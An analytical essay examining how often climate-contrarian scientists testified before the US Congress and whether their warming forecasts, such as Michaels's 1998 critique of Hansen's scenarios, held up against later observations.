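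Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue instead that Republican voters became more sceptical of climate change in a backlash against messages from Democratic leaders. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 and compared them with possible causes of the scepticism. If they are right, Gore may have done more to make Republican voters sceptical than Michaels or Lindzen did.

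Timing could help decide between these explanations, but yearly figures are too coarse. The number of think-tank books and the gap between the parties in Congress both grew quickly after 1990, so either could have driven the other. Merkley and Stecula have quarterly data, which can show which rose first, but the data start in 2001, when the parties in Congress were already far apart.

Republicans opposed health reform almost unanimously in 2009 and 2010 without needing dissenting scientists to persuade them. Their leaders had decided against cooperating with Obama on almost everything. This suggests that they would have opposed the Waxman–Markey climate bill in 2009 even if no contrarian had testified, though that decision can't explain why they moved so far on the environment in the 1990s.

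Members' private statements would be the most direct evidence of whether they voted no because they believed the contrarians, or accepted the science and used doubt as an excuse. One public case points to an excuse. Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican, had described climate change as a serious problem but, according to Skocpol, renounced those statements after the 2010 election to stay in line for the chairmanship of the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

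## How many of the scientists who testified were contrarians

Members who opposed climate bills often said scientists were divided. During the House debate on the Waxman–Markey bill, Paul Broun, a Georgia Republican, called human-caused climate change a hoax and said, "There is no scientific consensus." He could have honestly concluded that from the hearings if most of the scientists who testified had been contrarians.

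Three groups of researchers have counted the witnesses, and their results seem to conflict. *Scientists' views and positions on global warming and climate change* (Liu, Vedlitz and colleagues, 2015) found that scientists told Congress much the same as they told each other. McCright and Dunlap found that by the mid-1990s a handful of sceptics testified about as often as all other natural scientists. *Defeating cap-and-trade* (Nanko and Coan, 2024) found too many contrarians at the hearings that mattered most to climate bills. The results differ mostly because the researchers counted different people as contrarians and included different hearings.

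### 1,350 testimonies over 39 years

Liu and colleagues searched a database of congressional records for "climate change", "global warming" and "greenhouse gas", then dropped hearings that did not focus on the climate. That left 1,350 testimonies from 253 hearings, which more than twenty committees held between 1969 and 2007. Two research assistants trained for four weeks, then classified every testimony. They agreed more than 90% of the time on a trial batch of 40.

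The team counted a witness as a scientist if they appeared as a professor, researcher or analyst for a research institution, or for the research arm of an agency, company or non-profit group. By this rule, scientists gave 752 of the testimonies, or 56%, with repeat witnesses counted each time they testified. The rule considers a witness's job but not their field, so Armstrong, the marketing professor who forecast no warming in 2011, would have qualified if he had testified a few years earlier.

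The assistants recorded whether each witness said that climate change was happening, that human activity caused it at least in part, and that the government should act. In 384 of the 446 scientist testimonies with a view on the first point, the witness said climate change was happening, and in nine the witness said it was not. The question about the cause is a better test of whether a witness was a contrarian, because many contrarians accept that the planet has warmed.

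| Does human activity cause climate change, at least in part? | Testimonies by scientists | Share of stated views | Share of all scientist testimonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 78.3% | 29.3% |
| Not sure | 53 | 18.9% | 7.0% |
| No | 8 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| No stated view | 471 | — | 62.6% |

Sixty-one testimonies expressed doubt or denial that humans are causing climate change, which is 21.7% of the 281 that stated a view and 8.1% of all 752. Outright denial accounts for 1.1% of the total. An advocate could truthfully say that a fifth of the scientists doubted the human cause or that one in a hundred denied it, depending on which testimonies are counted.

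Which denominator to use depends on how we interpret the 471 testimonies that didn't address the cause of climate change. Many of those scientists probably came to talk about something else, such as crops or satellites, and may have taken the human cause for granted. Some may have avoided the subject. The 21.7% figure covers only testimonies that addressed the cause, so it better measures how divided the testimony was, while the 8.1% figure covers all the scientists' testimonies and better measures how often members heard any doubt. On average, they heard one doubtful scientist for every four hearings, and one who flatly denied a human cause for every 32.

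### Doubt under each party

When Democrats controlled both chambers, 28 of 182 stated views (15.4%) expressed doubt or denial. Under Republican control, 15 of 63 (23.8%) did. Most of the difference came from outright denial, which made up 1.1% of stated views under Democrats and 7.9% under Republicans. The share of scientists who were unsure hardly differed.

The numbers are small, and if party control made no difference, a gap in total doubt this large would still appear about 13% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap in denial, though that gap rests on two testimonies against five. Liu and colleagues report that the whole pattern would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. Their published counts put it closer to once in 60, possibly because their test also included testimonies with no stated view.

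The comparison probably makes Republican committees look better than it should. Republicans did not control both chambers between 1969 and 1994, so all the testimony under their control dates from 1995 or later, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was already finding signs of a human influence. Much of the testimony under Democrats came earlier, when a careful scientist might well have said the cause was still uncertain.

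The party figures also leave out 36 stated views from Congresses in which each party held one chamber. Subtracting the other two groups from the total shows that 18 of these said yes, 17 were unsure and one said no. Half were doubtful, a far higher share than under either party alone. Control was split from 1981 to 1986, and again for most of 2001 and 2002. Liu and colleagues do not break their results down by year, but if most of the 17 unsure scientists testified in the 1980s, they were describing the state of the science correctly. Pooling 39 years of testimony puts them in the same category as a scientist who said the same in 2005, when it meant disputing the science.

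The breakdown by employer does not help much either, because what the study calls advocacy organisations include both companies and environmental groups. Scientists from these organisations were the least likely to affirm a human cause, at 73.8% of stated views, against 82.3% for government scientists and 78.1% for academics. But the category would include both a scientist like Oppenheimer, of the Environmental Defense Fund, and one from a coal company, and their answers would partly cancel out.

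### Coding Lindzen, Michaels and Christy

A testimony counted as a "yes" if the witness said that human activity had at least partly caused climate change. Most of the best-known contrarians said this. The table applies the rule to one testimony each by Lindzen, Michaels and Christy. All three date from after 2007, so they are not in the study's data, but they show how the rule classifies such witnesses.

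| Testimony | What he said about the cause | Likely code | What he disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindzen, 2010 | Carbon dioxide warms the planet, by about 1°C for a doubling before feedbacks | Yes | Feedbacks amplify that warming |
| Michaels, 2010 | Human influence is obvious, and greenhouse gases account for up to 44% of the warming since 1950 | Yes | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming |
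| Christy, 2011 | Extra greenhouse gases have a warming influence | Yes | The effect is as large as official assessments say |

Michaels is the clearest case, since he gave a figure above zero for the human share. A strict coder might put Lindzen or Christy under "no stated view", because each described what carbon dioxide does in general and not what it had already done. Neither would count as a "no". Curry's 2017 statement that "we do not know how much humans have contributed" could go under "yes" or "not sure", depending on whether the coder thinks "how much" implies "some".

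So the 220 testimonies in the "yes" column may include some by the people whom Congress knew best as critics of the consensus. If Liu's assistants coded as "yes" all 13 testimonies that McCright and Dunlap's five sceptics gave from 1990 to 1997, recoding them as doubtful would raise the doubtful share from 21.7% to 26.3%, which is still a minority. Nobody has published a similar correction for 1998 to 2007.

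Liu and colleagues could have used a stricter standard. They write in their introduction that the IPCC attributes warming "mostly" to human activity. If coders had checked whether each witness attributed "most" of the warming to humans, they would have coded Michaels's 2010 testimony as "no". That rule would be unfair to witnesses before 2001, though, because the IPCC had not yet said "most". Coders would have had to judge each witness by the latest IPCC assessment at the time, which would still have put Michaels outside the mainstream in 2010.

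The policy results have a similar weakness. Of the 614 scientist testimonies that took a position, 587, or 95.6%, were "pro-action". The figure was still 89% under Republican Congresses. But the category covers adaptation as well as emissions cuts, and the study lists building sea walls as an example of adaptation, so a scientist who thought the warming was natural and wanted higher sea walls would count as pro-action. Fisher and colleagues asked more narrowly whether legislation should regulate carbon dioxide, and found that at least a third of the statements at hearings in 2005–06 opposed it. Their speakers included politicians and executives, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too wide to read the 95.6% as support for a climate bill.

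### Counting by name

McCright and Dunlap avoided the coding problem by not coding testimony. They listed five sceptics, using petitions the scientists had signed and earlier studies of the opposition, and looked for their names among the witnesses. Lindzen counts as a sceptic under this method no matter how much of the mainstream account he accepts in his testimony. But a witness who isn't on the list can't be counted as a sceptic. Christy and Nierenberg were not on it, although Nierenberg told Rohrabacher's subcommittee in 1995 that it was safe to wait.

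They also chose hearings more narrowly, searching an index of congressional publications under "greenhouse effect" and keeping only hearings mainly about global warming. Of the 287 testimonies, 104 came from administrators of government agencies and programmes, and 80 came from natural scientists who had no ties to industry or environmental groups and were not on the list of sceptics.

The five sceptics gave 13 testimonies, which is 4.5% of the total but 14% of the 93 by natural scientists. The 14% figure leaves out administrators, some of whom were scientists. Mahlman worked for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and Watson for the White House science office, so the study may well have classed both as administrators, though both explained the science to Rohrabacher's subcommittee. Counting all 104 administrators as scientists would lower the sceptics' share to 6.6%, so the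 true figure is between 6.6% and 14%.

The claim that the sceptics reached parity with other natural scientists rests on a few testimonies in a few years. In 1992, when governments agreed a climate convention in Rio de Janeiro, the sceptics testified twice and other natural scientists 34 times. From 1995 to 1997 the two groups testified about equally often, but the sceptics testified only six times, four of them in 1996. In 1997 each group gave one of the 26 testimonies. McCright and Dunlap describe this as a conspicuous rise in the sceptics' visibility. The sceptics did become a much larger share of the scientists testifying, but they testified only slightly more often than before, and their share grew mainly because Congress had stopped inviting most of the other scientists.

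In 1997, industry representatives and conservative think-tank fellows gave 13 of the 26 testimonies, and sceptics gave only one. A member who attended that year's hearings would have heard far more from businesses and their allies than from any scientist, mainstream or contrarian.

### The hearings that dealt with cap-and-trade

Nanko and Coan listed all witnesses at cap-and-trade and climate science hearings from 2003 to 2010, the years just before the Waxman–Markey bill failed, and matched the list with records of interest groups, lobbying and Congress. They found that contrarians had disproportionate access to central hearings in the committees with authority over cap-and-trade bills, and that scientists known to deny the consensus were over-represented.

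This can be true even if Liu and colleagues are right about the average. Suppose 100 climate hearings each have three scientists, and ten of the hearings are held by committees that write the bill. If one contrarian testifies at each of those ten and none testify elsewhere, contrarians will be 3.3% of all the scientists but a third of those at the ten hearings. The 253 hearings they studied included sessions of committees on agriculture, small business and transportation, where a chair had less reason to look for someone to dispute the greenhouse effect.

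Nanko and Coan also counted contrarians who were not scientists, some of whom were among the most prominent. Inside Climate News' *In Congressional Hearings, Amateurs Invited to Confuse Climate Science* (2009) complained that Inhofe, Barton and another Republican, John Shimkus, seated people with no credentials in climate science beside respected researchers, using the minority's right to invite witnesses. At one House hearing the Republicans' only witness was Christopher Monckton, a British journalist and former adviser to Margaret Thatcher, who told the committee to "have the courage to do nothing". Jay Inslee, a Washington Democrat, took this as a sign that Republicans could not find a scientist to deny the consensus, according to Inside Climate News' *Eminent U.S. Climate Researchers Stand United on Science, Policy Action*. A count of contrarian scientists would leave Monckton out, although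 he had all the time allotted to the minority.

The most contentious result is that contrarian witnesses were more common where the fossil fuel industry spent more on lobbying and campaign contributions. Neither of the older studies could show this correlation. Nanko and Coan think it suggests a coordinated effort to obstruct legislation. They may be right, but the correlation also fits other explanations. Companies lobby hardest when a bill has a chance of passing, and committees then hold more hearings on it, with more seats for opponents. Members from coal and oil states attract industry donations and might have invited contrarians without any prompting. To test these explanations well, researchers would have to look at who suggested each witness.

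### Measured against the scientific literature

We need a baseline to judge whether contrarians were over-represented among the scientists who testified. Cook and colleagues surveyed the scientific literature in 2013 and put the consensus on human-caused warming at more than 97%, according to *You are right. I am ALARMED -- But by Climate Change Counter Movement* (2020). *Who are the 3 Per Cent?* (Young and Fitz, 2021) similarly puts 97% of scientists on one side and 3% on the other.

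Whether Liu's figures match that baseline depends on how one counts the 53 "not sure" testimonies. Outright denial made up 2.8% of the views stated at hearings, almost the same as the 3% in the field, but doubt and denial together made up 21.7%, about seven times as much. Congress heard a fair sample of the field if the unsure witnesses were mostly cautious scientists in the 1980s, but far too much doubt if they were mostly like Curry, who withheld judgement after the IPCC had reached a conclusion. The published totals don't separate the two groups, and a survey from 2013 is a poor baseline for testimony given in 1979.

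Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the "near-complete scientific agreement" in the field reached Congress consistently. Agreement among the scientists who stated a view was 78%, even under a rule that counted some contrarians as agreeing. They are right that most of the scientists who took a position accepted a human cause, even when Republicans ran both chambers, so a member who attended hearings regularly had little excuse for Broun's belief that there was no consensus. These counts can't show whether the minority was large enough to affect the fate of a bill.

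The studies are fairly consistent once their differences in scope are taken into account. Contrarians were a minority of the scientists who testified across all climate hearings up to 2007, though probably a larger minority than among climate scientists as a whole. Their share rose after 1994, mainly because committees called fewer mainstream scientists, and in the years before 2010 they were concentrated at hearings on cap-and-trade and climate science. How concentrated they were is the least certain finding, because it depends on whether a researcher counts people like Pielke as contrarians.

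All three counts stop by 2010, before some of the most lopsided hearings. In December 2015 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chaired a Senate science subcommittee, held a hearing called "Data or Dogma?" He invited three scientists, including Christy, and a commentator, all known for contrarian views, according to AIP. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, 2026) covers Congress up to 2023 and finds that contrarian speech increased, but it studies speeches by members, not testimony by witnesses.

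## Whether the contrarian witnesses' claims proved right

Mainstream scientists outnumbered contrarians at the hearings, but a small minority can still be right. Enough time has passed to check the warming estimates that some witnesses gave Congress. Michaels, Christy and Lindzen all underestimated the warming, though Christy's main criticism of climate models has largely held up for one part of the atmosphere. Hansen, the best-known mainstream witness, overestimated it. A witness can also be wrong for good reasons, so it matters what scientists knew at the time as well as what happened later.

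### Michaels and the missing scenarios

According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the House Small Business Committee held a hearing on 29 July 1998 on whether and how much the earth was warming. Michaels told members that Hansen's model had predicted 0.45°C of warming between 1988 and 1997, while surface thermometers showed only 0.11°C. He called the forecast "an astounding failure" in his testimony, which the Cato Institute (1998) published.

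Hansen had published three projections because he couldn't know how fast emissions would grow. In Scenario A, greenhouse gases grew exponentially; in B, they grew more slowly; and in C, drastic cuts stopped their growth by 2000. He wrote in his paper that A would eventually be "on the high side of reality" and that B was perhaps the most plausible. The blogger Tim Lambert compared the graphs in *Pat Michaels* (2006) and showed that Michaels had erased B and C from his version.

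Including the missing lines changes the verdict. RealClimate has compared all three scenarios with observations several times, using trends that start in 1984, when Hansen's group ran the simulations. The table gives the trends in °C per decade from the first comparison, from RealClimate (2018) and from RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*.

| Period | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Observed |
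|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2006 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| 1984–2017 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 1984–2025 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Scenario A, the only one Michaels showed, was too warm in every period, so he was right about that scenario. But Scenarios B and C matched the observations closely up to 2006, and the observed trend has since been between them. Over the longest period, A was about 50% too high and B about 25% too high, both errors far smaller than a factor of four.

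Michaels's choice of years also made the error look larger. The last year of real data in Hansen's graph was 1987, and 1988 was 0.07°C warmer. If Michaels had started from 1987, as Lambert argues he should have, Scenario A would have predicted 0.44°C of warming against an observed 0.18°C, or about two and a half times the observed amount. The comparison covers too short a period to judge a climate model, since moving the starting point by one year changes the result so much.

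Michaels later defended himself by pointing out that Hansen had told senators Scenario A was "business as usual". He argued that no major emissions law had passed in the following decade, so business had gone on as usual and the other scenarios were irrelevant. But Scenario A also assumed rapid growth in chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments had cut sharply under the Montreal Protocol.

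Michaels also used the comparison to argue that the model itself was wrong. But a model with perfect physics will still predict too much warming if its inputs include too much greenhouse gas. He knew about this possibility, because in the same testimony he told members that carbon dioxide was building up at about 60% of the rate scientists usually projected and that methane was levelling off. This was the main reason his comparison was unfair, but he presented it as further evidence against the models.

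The Cato Institute's 1999 handbook for Congress repeated the comparison with Scenario A alone. Michaels and a colleague described all three scenarios in a 2018 *Wall Street Journal* article (reproduced in Cato Institute, 2018).

### Correcting Hansen's projections for actual emissions

A climate projection combines a forecast of emissions with a model of how the climate responds to them. Nobody should have expected Hansen, a physicist, to foresee the Montreal Protocol. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues separated the emissions forecasts from the climate models for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*.

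They used radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. For each model they calculated how much warming went with each unit of forcing, then scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling. They did the same for the real world and compared the two. They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 means the projection did worse than assuming no change.

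| Scenario | Growth in forcing, compared with reality | Skill on temperature alone | Skill after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% too fast | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27% too fast | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Too slow | 0.66 | 0.28 |

After the correction, even the scenario that Michaels had called a failure scores well. Scenario C scores worse because its forcing, the denominator of the ratio, barely changes after 2000, which makes the ratio unreliable. The margins of error are wide, from 0.41 to 0.98 for Scenario B.

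Hansen's model was still somewhat too warm. Scenario B overestimated the warming from 1988 to 2017 by about 54%. Allowing for the excess forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27) reduces the overestimate to about 21%. Hausfather and colleagues consider a gap of this kind consistent with observations, given the uncertainties, but it likely arose because the model's climate sensitivity, 4.2°C, was too high. RealClimate suggests that 3.6°C would have fitted better, and Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?* puts the figure at about 3.4°C.

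One of Hausfather's co-authors, Gavin Schmidt, works at the institute Hansen led and writes for RealClimate, so these are not disinterested judges. But Steve McIntyre, a prominent critic of the hockey stick graph, also accepted Scenario B as a reasonable basis for comparison. He wrote in Climate Audit's *Hansen Update* (2008) that its emissions were close enough to the real ones to use unless NASA reran the old model with the actual figures.

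### The warming Michaels expected

Michaels gave the committee his own forecast of 1.0°C of warming over the century, or about 0.1°C per decade. He started with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1995 central estimate of 2.0°C by 2100, down from 3.2°C in its 1990 report. He then subtracted 0.3°C because newer work had found a weaker direct effect of carbon dioxide, another 0.3°C for methane, and 0.4°C for the slower build-up of carbon dioxide.

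The surface has warmed about twice as fast as Michaels's figure of 1.0°C implied. *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) reports a trend of 0.205°C per decade from 1979 to 2025 in a standard British record. Roy Spencer is Christy's long-standing collaborator and has no reason to exaggerate the trend. If that rate continues, the world will warm by 1.0°C in about fifty years.

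He was right that the panel had been lowering its estimates, and the forcing in its 1990 projection grew 55% too fast. But he expected the estimates to keep falling, and the decline had ended by 2001, when the panel gave a range of 1.4 to 5.8°C.

Citing new research, he told members that the concentration of methane in the atmosphere was unlikely to rise appreciably in the next 100 years. He had good evidence for a slowdown, but not for one that would last a century. The concentration hardly rose for about eight years, then began to climb again, and it is now nearly a tenth higher than in 1998.

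### How satellites came to show cooling

Michaels had stronger support for another claim in 1998, that satellites, "our only truly global measure", showed the lower atmosphere had cooled by 0.24°C over the decade. According to the Cato Institute, he described a statistically significant cooling trend over 18.5 years in other testimony from that period. The figures came from the record that Christy and Spencer had built.

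Satellites measure air temperature indirectly, from the microwaves that oxygen molecules give off. Warmer oxygen gives off more of them. An instrument called a microwave sounder measures this radiation at several frequencies, each of which comes mostly from a different thick layer of the atmosphere. Scientists then convert the brightness of the radiation to a temperature and join the measurements from a series of satellites into one record. A trend of a tenth of a degree per decade is tiny compared with the adjustments they have to make in the process.

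In the late 1990s Spencer estimated that temperatures had fallen by about 0.05°C per decade since 1979. Two errors in the adjustments to the data had made his estimate of the trend too low.

The first error came from the satellites' loss of height. Christy and Spencer isolated the lower atmosphere by combining readings the instrument took straight down with readings it took at an angle. Thin air at the edge of space slowly drags a satellite down, which changes those angles and makes the air below appear to be cooling. Scientists at a rival group, Remote Sensing Systems, published this finding in August 1998, about two weeks after Michaels testified. Correcting for the lost height changed the trend for 1979 to 1995 from 0.05°C of cooling per decade to 0.07°C of warming.

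The second error involved the time of day. A satellite should pass over each place at the same local time, but its orbit drifts. If it passes at two in the afternoon one year and at five a few years later, the air will seem to have cooled. Christy and Spencer had adjusted for this, but in 2005 the rival group showed that the adjustment went in the wrong direction in the tropics. Christy and Spencer accepted the correction, which raised their global trend from about 0.09 to 0.12°C per decade.

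*UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (Spencer, 2026) reports that their record warmed by 0.16°C per decade from January 1979 to May 2026, or about three-quarters of a degree in total. That is still less than the surface trend. Some of the change since the 1990s comes from the corrections and some from the warm years that followed.

Michaels could not fairly be expected to have known about the satellites' lost height when he testified. Participants in a U.S. Senate hearing around 2000 were still discussing a "substantial disparity" between the satellite and surface trends. But surface thermometers did show warming, and he chose to trust the record that supported his view.

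Michaels also used the satellite record to dispute the IPCC's view that sulphate particles from burning coal were hiding some of the warming. He argued that the southern hemisphere has hardly any sulphate and should therefore have warmed quickly, but the satellites showed it cooling. Christy and Spencer's current record shows the oceans, which cover most of the southern hemisphere, warming at 0.13°C per decade.

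Christy claimed some thirty years into the record that the warming trend was only 0.09°C per decade. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts contrarian arguments, cites an analysis that removed the effects of volcanoes, the sun and El Niño (the periodic warming of the Pacific) from several temperature records. With these effects removed, Christy's own satellite data showed a trend of 0.16°C per decade.

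### The models and the tropical upper air

Christy's criticism of the models has held up much better. Most climate models predict that the air several miles above the tropics will warm faster than the surface, because water vapour rising in thunderstorms condenses there and releases heat. If that air warms more slowly than predicted, the models may be simulating storms, clouds or water vapour incorrectly.

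*Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* (Spencer 2026) uses Christy's figures to compare 39 climate models with weather balloons, satellites and the merged records that forecasters use. All 39 models warm faster than all three kinds of observation. Spencer believes that water vapour amplifies warming too strongly in the models, and notes that those that warm the upper air most tend to have the strongest water vapour feedback.

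The IPCC largely accepts the mismatch, though not Spencer's conclusion. In 2021 it judged with medium confidence that models overestimated the warming of the tropical upper air between 1979 and 2014 by at least 0.1°C per decade. It attributed part of the error to the models warming the tropical sea surface too much, or in the wrong places. That sea-surface error might come from the models' physics, or from natural variation that cooled parts of the Pacific in those decades.

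In May 2015 Christy made a much broader claim, writing to the House Natural Resources Committee that the average model warmed the global atmosphere three times as fast as it had actually warmed. dana1981 (2015), in *Congress manufactures doubt and denial in climate change hearing*, objected that his graph showed only the middle troposphere, roughly five to nine miles up, while in his spoken testimony he referred simply to the atmosphere and the planet. According to RealClimate, models of that generation fit the observed surface trend well.

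Critics including Schmidt also objected to how Christy drew the graph. He lined up the models and the observations at the start of the record, so the whole difference appeared at the end. The warming trends he gave Congress in 2017 were 0.27°C per decade in the models and 0.11°C in the observations, which produce a gap of about 0.6°C after 38 years. If he had lined them up on their average over the whole period, the models would have started about 0.3°C below the observations and ended about 0.3°C above them. The trends are the same in both versions, so he did not invent the mismatch, but his version makes it look worse.

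The critics also faulted Christy for plotting averages without showing how much the models differed or how far off the measurements might be. These uncertainty ranges matter because research groups that start from the same satellite readings get different trends. Including the ranges doesn't remove the mismatch in the tropics, as the IPCC's judgement shows, but members needed them to see how confident Christy could be.

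The newest models also provide some support for the contrarians. On average, they simulate surface warming about 25% faster than observed since 1970, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, because some of them are far too sensitive to carbon dioxide. The IPCC made its own estimates for its 2021 projections instead of using the models' simple average. Christy's factor of three was badly wrong for the surface, but a witness who said that some models overestimated warming would have been right.

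### Lindzen's low sensitivity

Lindzen told Congress in 2010 that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and called it virtually certain that the figure was above 1.5°C. The IPCC's likely range when Lindzen testified was 2 to 4.5°C, so his estimate was already well below it, and the lower end has since risen.

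In the feedback formula he showed the committee, a sensitivity of 2.5 to 4°C requires a feedback factor, f, of 0.6 to 0.75, but his value was −0.6. He and the IPCC therefore disagreed about whether atmospheric feedbacks reduce or amplify warming.

The temperature record allows a rough check of Lindzen's estimate of climate sensitivity. Since 1979 the surface has warmed by a little under 1°C, and carbon dioxide has risen by about a quarter, which has roughly a third of the warming effect of a doubling. By Lindzen's estimate, that rise would eventually cause about 0.24°C of warming. Other greenhouse gases would add to this, but not nearly enough to explain the rest. Natural variation would have to account for most of the warming, and it would have had to keep pushing temperatures up for more than four decades.

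Lindzen's best-known proposed mechanism was the "iris", which he and two colleagues published in 2001. Thin, high clouds in the tropics trap heat. He thought storms over warmer water would rain more efficiently and leave less moisture to form these clouds, so the atmosphere would open like the iris of an eye and let more heat escape into space. Other researchers looked for the effect in satellite data and mostly found it much weaker, or found that the loss of cloud also let in more sunlight.

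In 2021 the IPCC still thought, with low confidence, that shrinking high clouds probably offset a little of the warming, but it concluded that clouds as a whole make warming worse. Lindzen may have identified a real process but greatly overestimated its strength.

Michaels made a similar error in 1998, when he repeated a forecast he had first given Congress in 1989, that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.0 to 1.5°C of warming. In 1989, the top of his range matched the bottom of the mainstream range. Armstrong's 2011 forecast of no long-term warming has proved the least accurate, because the observed trend has risen since then.

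### Mainstream claims that failed

Hansen's most controversial statement in 1988 was that he was 99% sure the warming was not a chance fluctuation. RealClimate later found that the temperatures of the 1980s were well outside a model's estimate of the range natural causes alone would have produced. His conclusion was right, but many colleagues had good reason to think it premature, because scientists then knew much less about how far temperatures vary naturally.

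He also told senators that 1988 would be the warmest year on record unless there was a "remarkable, improbable cooling", according to press coverage reprinted by MasterResource, a free-market blog. The year did set the record. In his paper, he predicted that temperatures would reach and stay at about 0.4°C above their earlier average "within the next several years". Lambert counts this as a success because temperatures reached that level in 1998, but ten years is longer than "several" usually means.

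A prediction from the 1991 hearing on research priorities failed more clearly. Mahlman and Cicerone agreed with Lindzen that useful answers from models were about ten years away. Scientists learned a great deal about the cause of the warming in the following decades, but were slower to improve their estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C in both 1990 and 2013, and the panel did not narrow it substantially until 2021, thirty years after the hearing.

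Hansen still disagrees with the mainstream, but now because he thinks its estimate of climate sensitivity is too low. According to collapse2050, in *Mainstream Climate Models Underestimate Imminent Warming*, he puts sensitivity at 4 to 5°C and is more than 99% certain that it exceeds the IPCC's best estimate. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, argue that cooling from pollution particles kept growing until 2005 and masked part of the warming. If so, the actual forcing grew more slowly than most researchers think, and the 1988 model looks less oversensitive than it does in Hausfather's comparison. The forecast for 2026 can soon be checked, but one hot year will not settle the argument about sensitivity.

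Nobody has scored a random sample of testimony from both sides. Critics picked out Michaels's graph because it was so bad, and people remember Hansen's testimony partly because he was right. The contrarians' errors on the size of the warming are too large and too consistent for this selection to explain, but these cases shouldn't be used to calculate an error rate.

### Costs of laws that never passed

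Economists also gave Congress numbers. In July 1997 John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican who chaired the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, cited a model in which holding emissions at 1990 levels by 2010 would cost about 2.4% of national output. In the transcript, the committee's *Global Climate Change* (1998), he also cites some 2,500 economists who thought the country could address climate change cost-effectively. In 1997 Montgomery's group also forecast the carbon price that the planned treaty would require in 2010.

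Each of these forecasts describes what would happen if Congress adopted a policy. Congress did not adopt it, so the forecasts cannot be tested. There was no national carbon price in 2010 to compare with the one Montgomery forecast, and no cap whose cost could be measured. The optimists' forecasts cannot be tested for the same reason, and neither can Michaels's claim, which he took from a mainstream scientist, that the Kyoto Protocol would have lowered temperatures in 2050 by only 0.07°C. Hansen's projections also depended on a condition, the path of emissions, but the world kept emitting greenhouse gases, so researchers could measure the warming and adjust for the difference between assumed and actual emissions.

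Researchers can still check a forecast's assumptions. Montgomery's group assumed that clean energy would never get cheaper. Solar and wind power have since become much cheaper, so the group probably overestimated the long-run cost of cutting emissions. These later price drops do not give a corrected figure for 2010, when solar power was still expensive.

### Errors, omissions and motives

The contrarians' mistakes do not prove that funding influenced their claims. Michaels received money from industry and Christy is not known to have, yet both expected too little warming. Hansen, who drew a government salary, expected too much. To find an effect of funding, researchers would have to compare funded and unfunded contrarians on the same questions. Even then, a difference might only mean that companies had chosen scientists who already expected little warming.

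Mistakes are also poor evidence of bad faith. Christy and Spencer's two satellite errors both made the warming look smaller, which suited their views, and they may have searched less hard for errors in that direction. But they published their methods and corrected the record after rivals found the errors. Spencer now reports a warming trend every month on his blog. Mulvey accuses Christy of continuing to promote outdated interpretations after the corrections. That charge fits Christy's claims about the global atmosphere better than his claims about the tropics.

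Knowingly leaving out evidence is much worse than making a bad forecast, and it reveals more about a witness. The economist and columnist Paul Krugman called Michaels's 1998 testimony "fraud, pure and simple". Fraud requires intent, and Michaels denied the charge. He may have convinced himself that only Scenario A mattered, but he had seen the other two scenarios and removed them before telling Congress that the model had failed.

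The committee could have caught this omission more easily than the satellite errors. Hansen had attached his paper to his 1988 testimony, so a graph with all three scenarios had been available to Congress for ten years.

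## Whether balanced panels changed minds and delayed legislation

Michaels's edited graph could have delayed a climate law only if somebody believed it and acted on that belief, either a member of Congress at the hearing or a voter who read about it and put pressure on a member. The claim that contrarian witnesses delayed legislation therefore assumes that testimony changed what members believed, either directly or through the press and the public, or changed what voters believed, and that these beliefs affected votes. Psychologists have tested part of the effect on the public in experiments, but their subjects were students, online workers and other members of the public, not legislators. The evidence about members comes from speeches and votes, which are much harder to interpret.

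### What two disagreeing experts do to an audience

*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) reports a deliberately hard test of the idea. Koehler showed American online workers a table with the exact number of critics who had given each of ten unnamed films a good, mixed or bad review. Some participants also read an excerpt from each film's best review and one from its worst, and he told them how he had chosen the excerpts. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score on a review website.

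People who read the excerpts were worse at telling films that critics agreed were good from films that divided them, even though the table already showed how far the critics agreed. Koehler ran three versions, with 740 participants after exclusions, and the effect was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. It was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt first and so couldn't skip it. The excerpts lowered the average estimate for the good films modestly, by 1.6 to 4.9 points out of 100.

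He then repeated the test with 393 people and a real poll of leading economists. In the poll, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules, and 2% disagreed. On questions with this much agreement, reading one comment from each side made participants think the economists agreed less. It also made participants less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on questions that divided the economists, such as the minimum wage.

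Koehler thinks people may not account for how evidence was selected. In an older experiment, people who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard thought worse of guards in general, even when they knew the researchers had picked him because he was unusually cruel. Members of Congress are in a similar position when they know a party invited a witness because he disagrees with his field.

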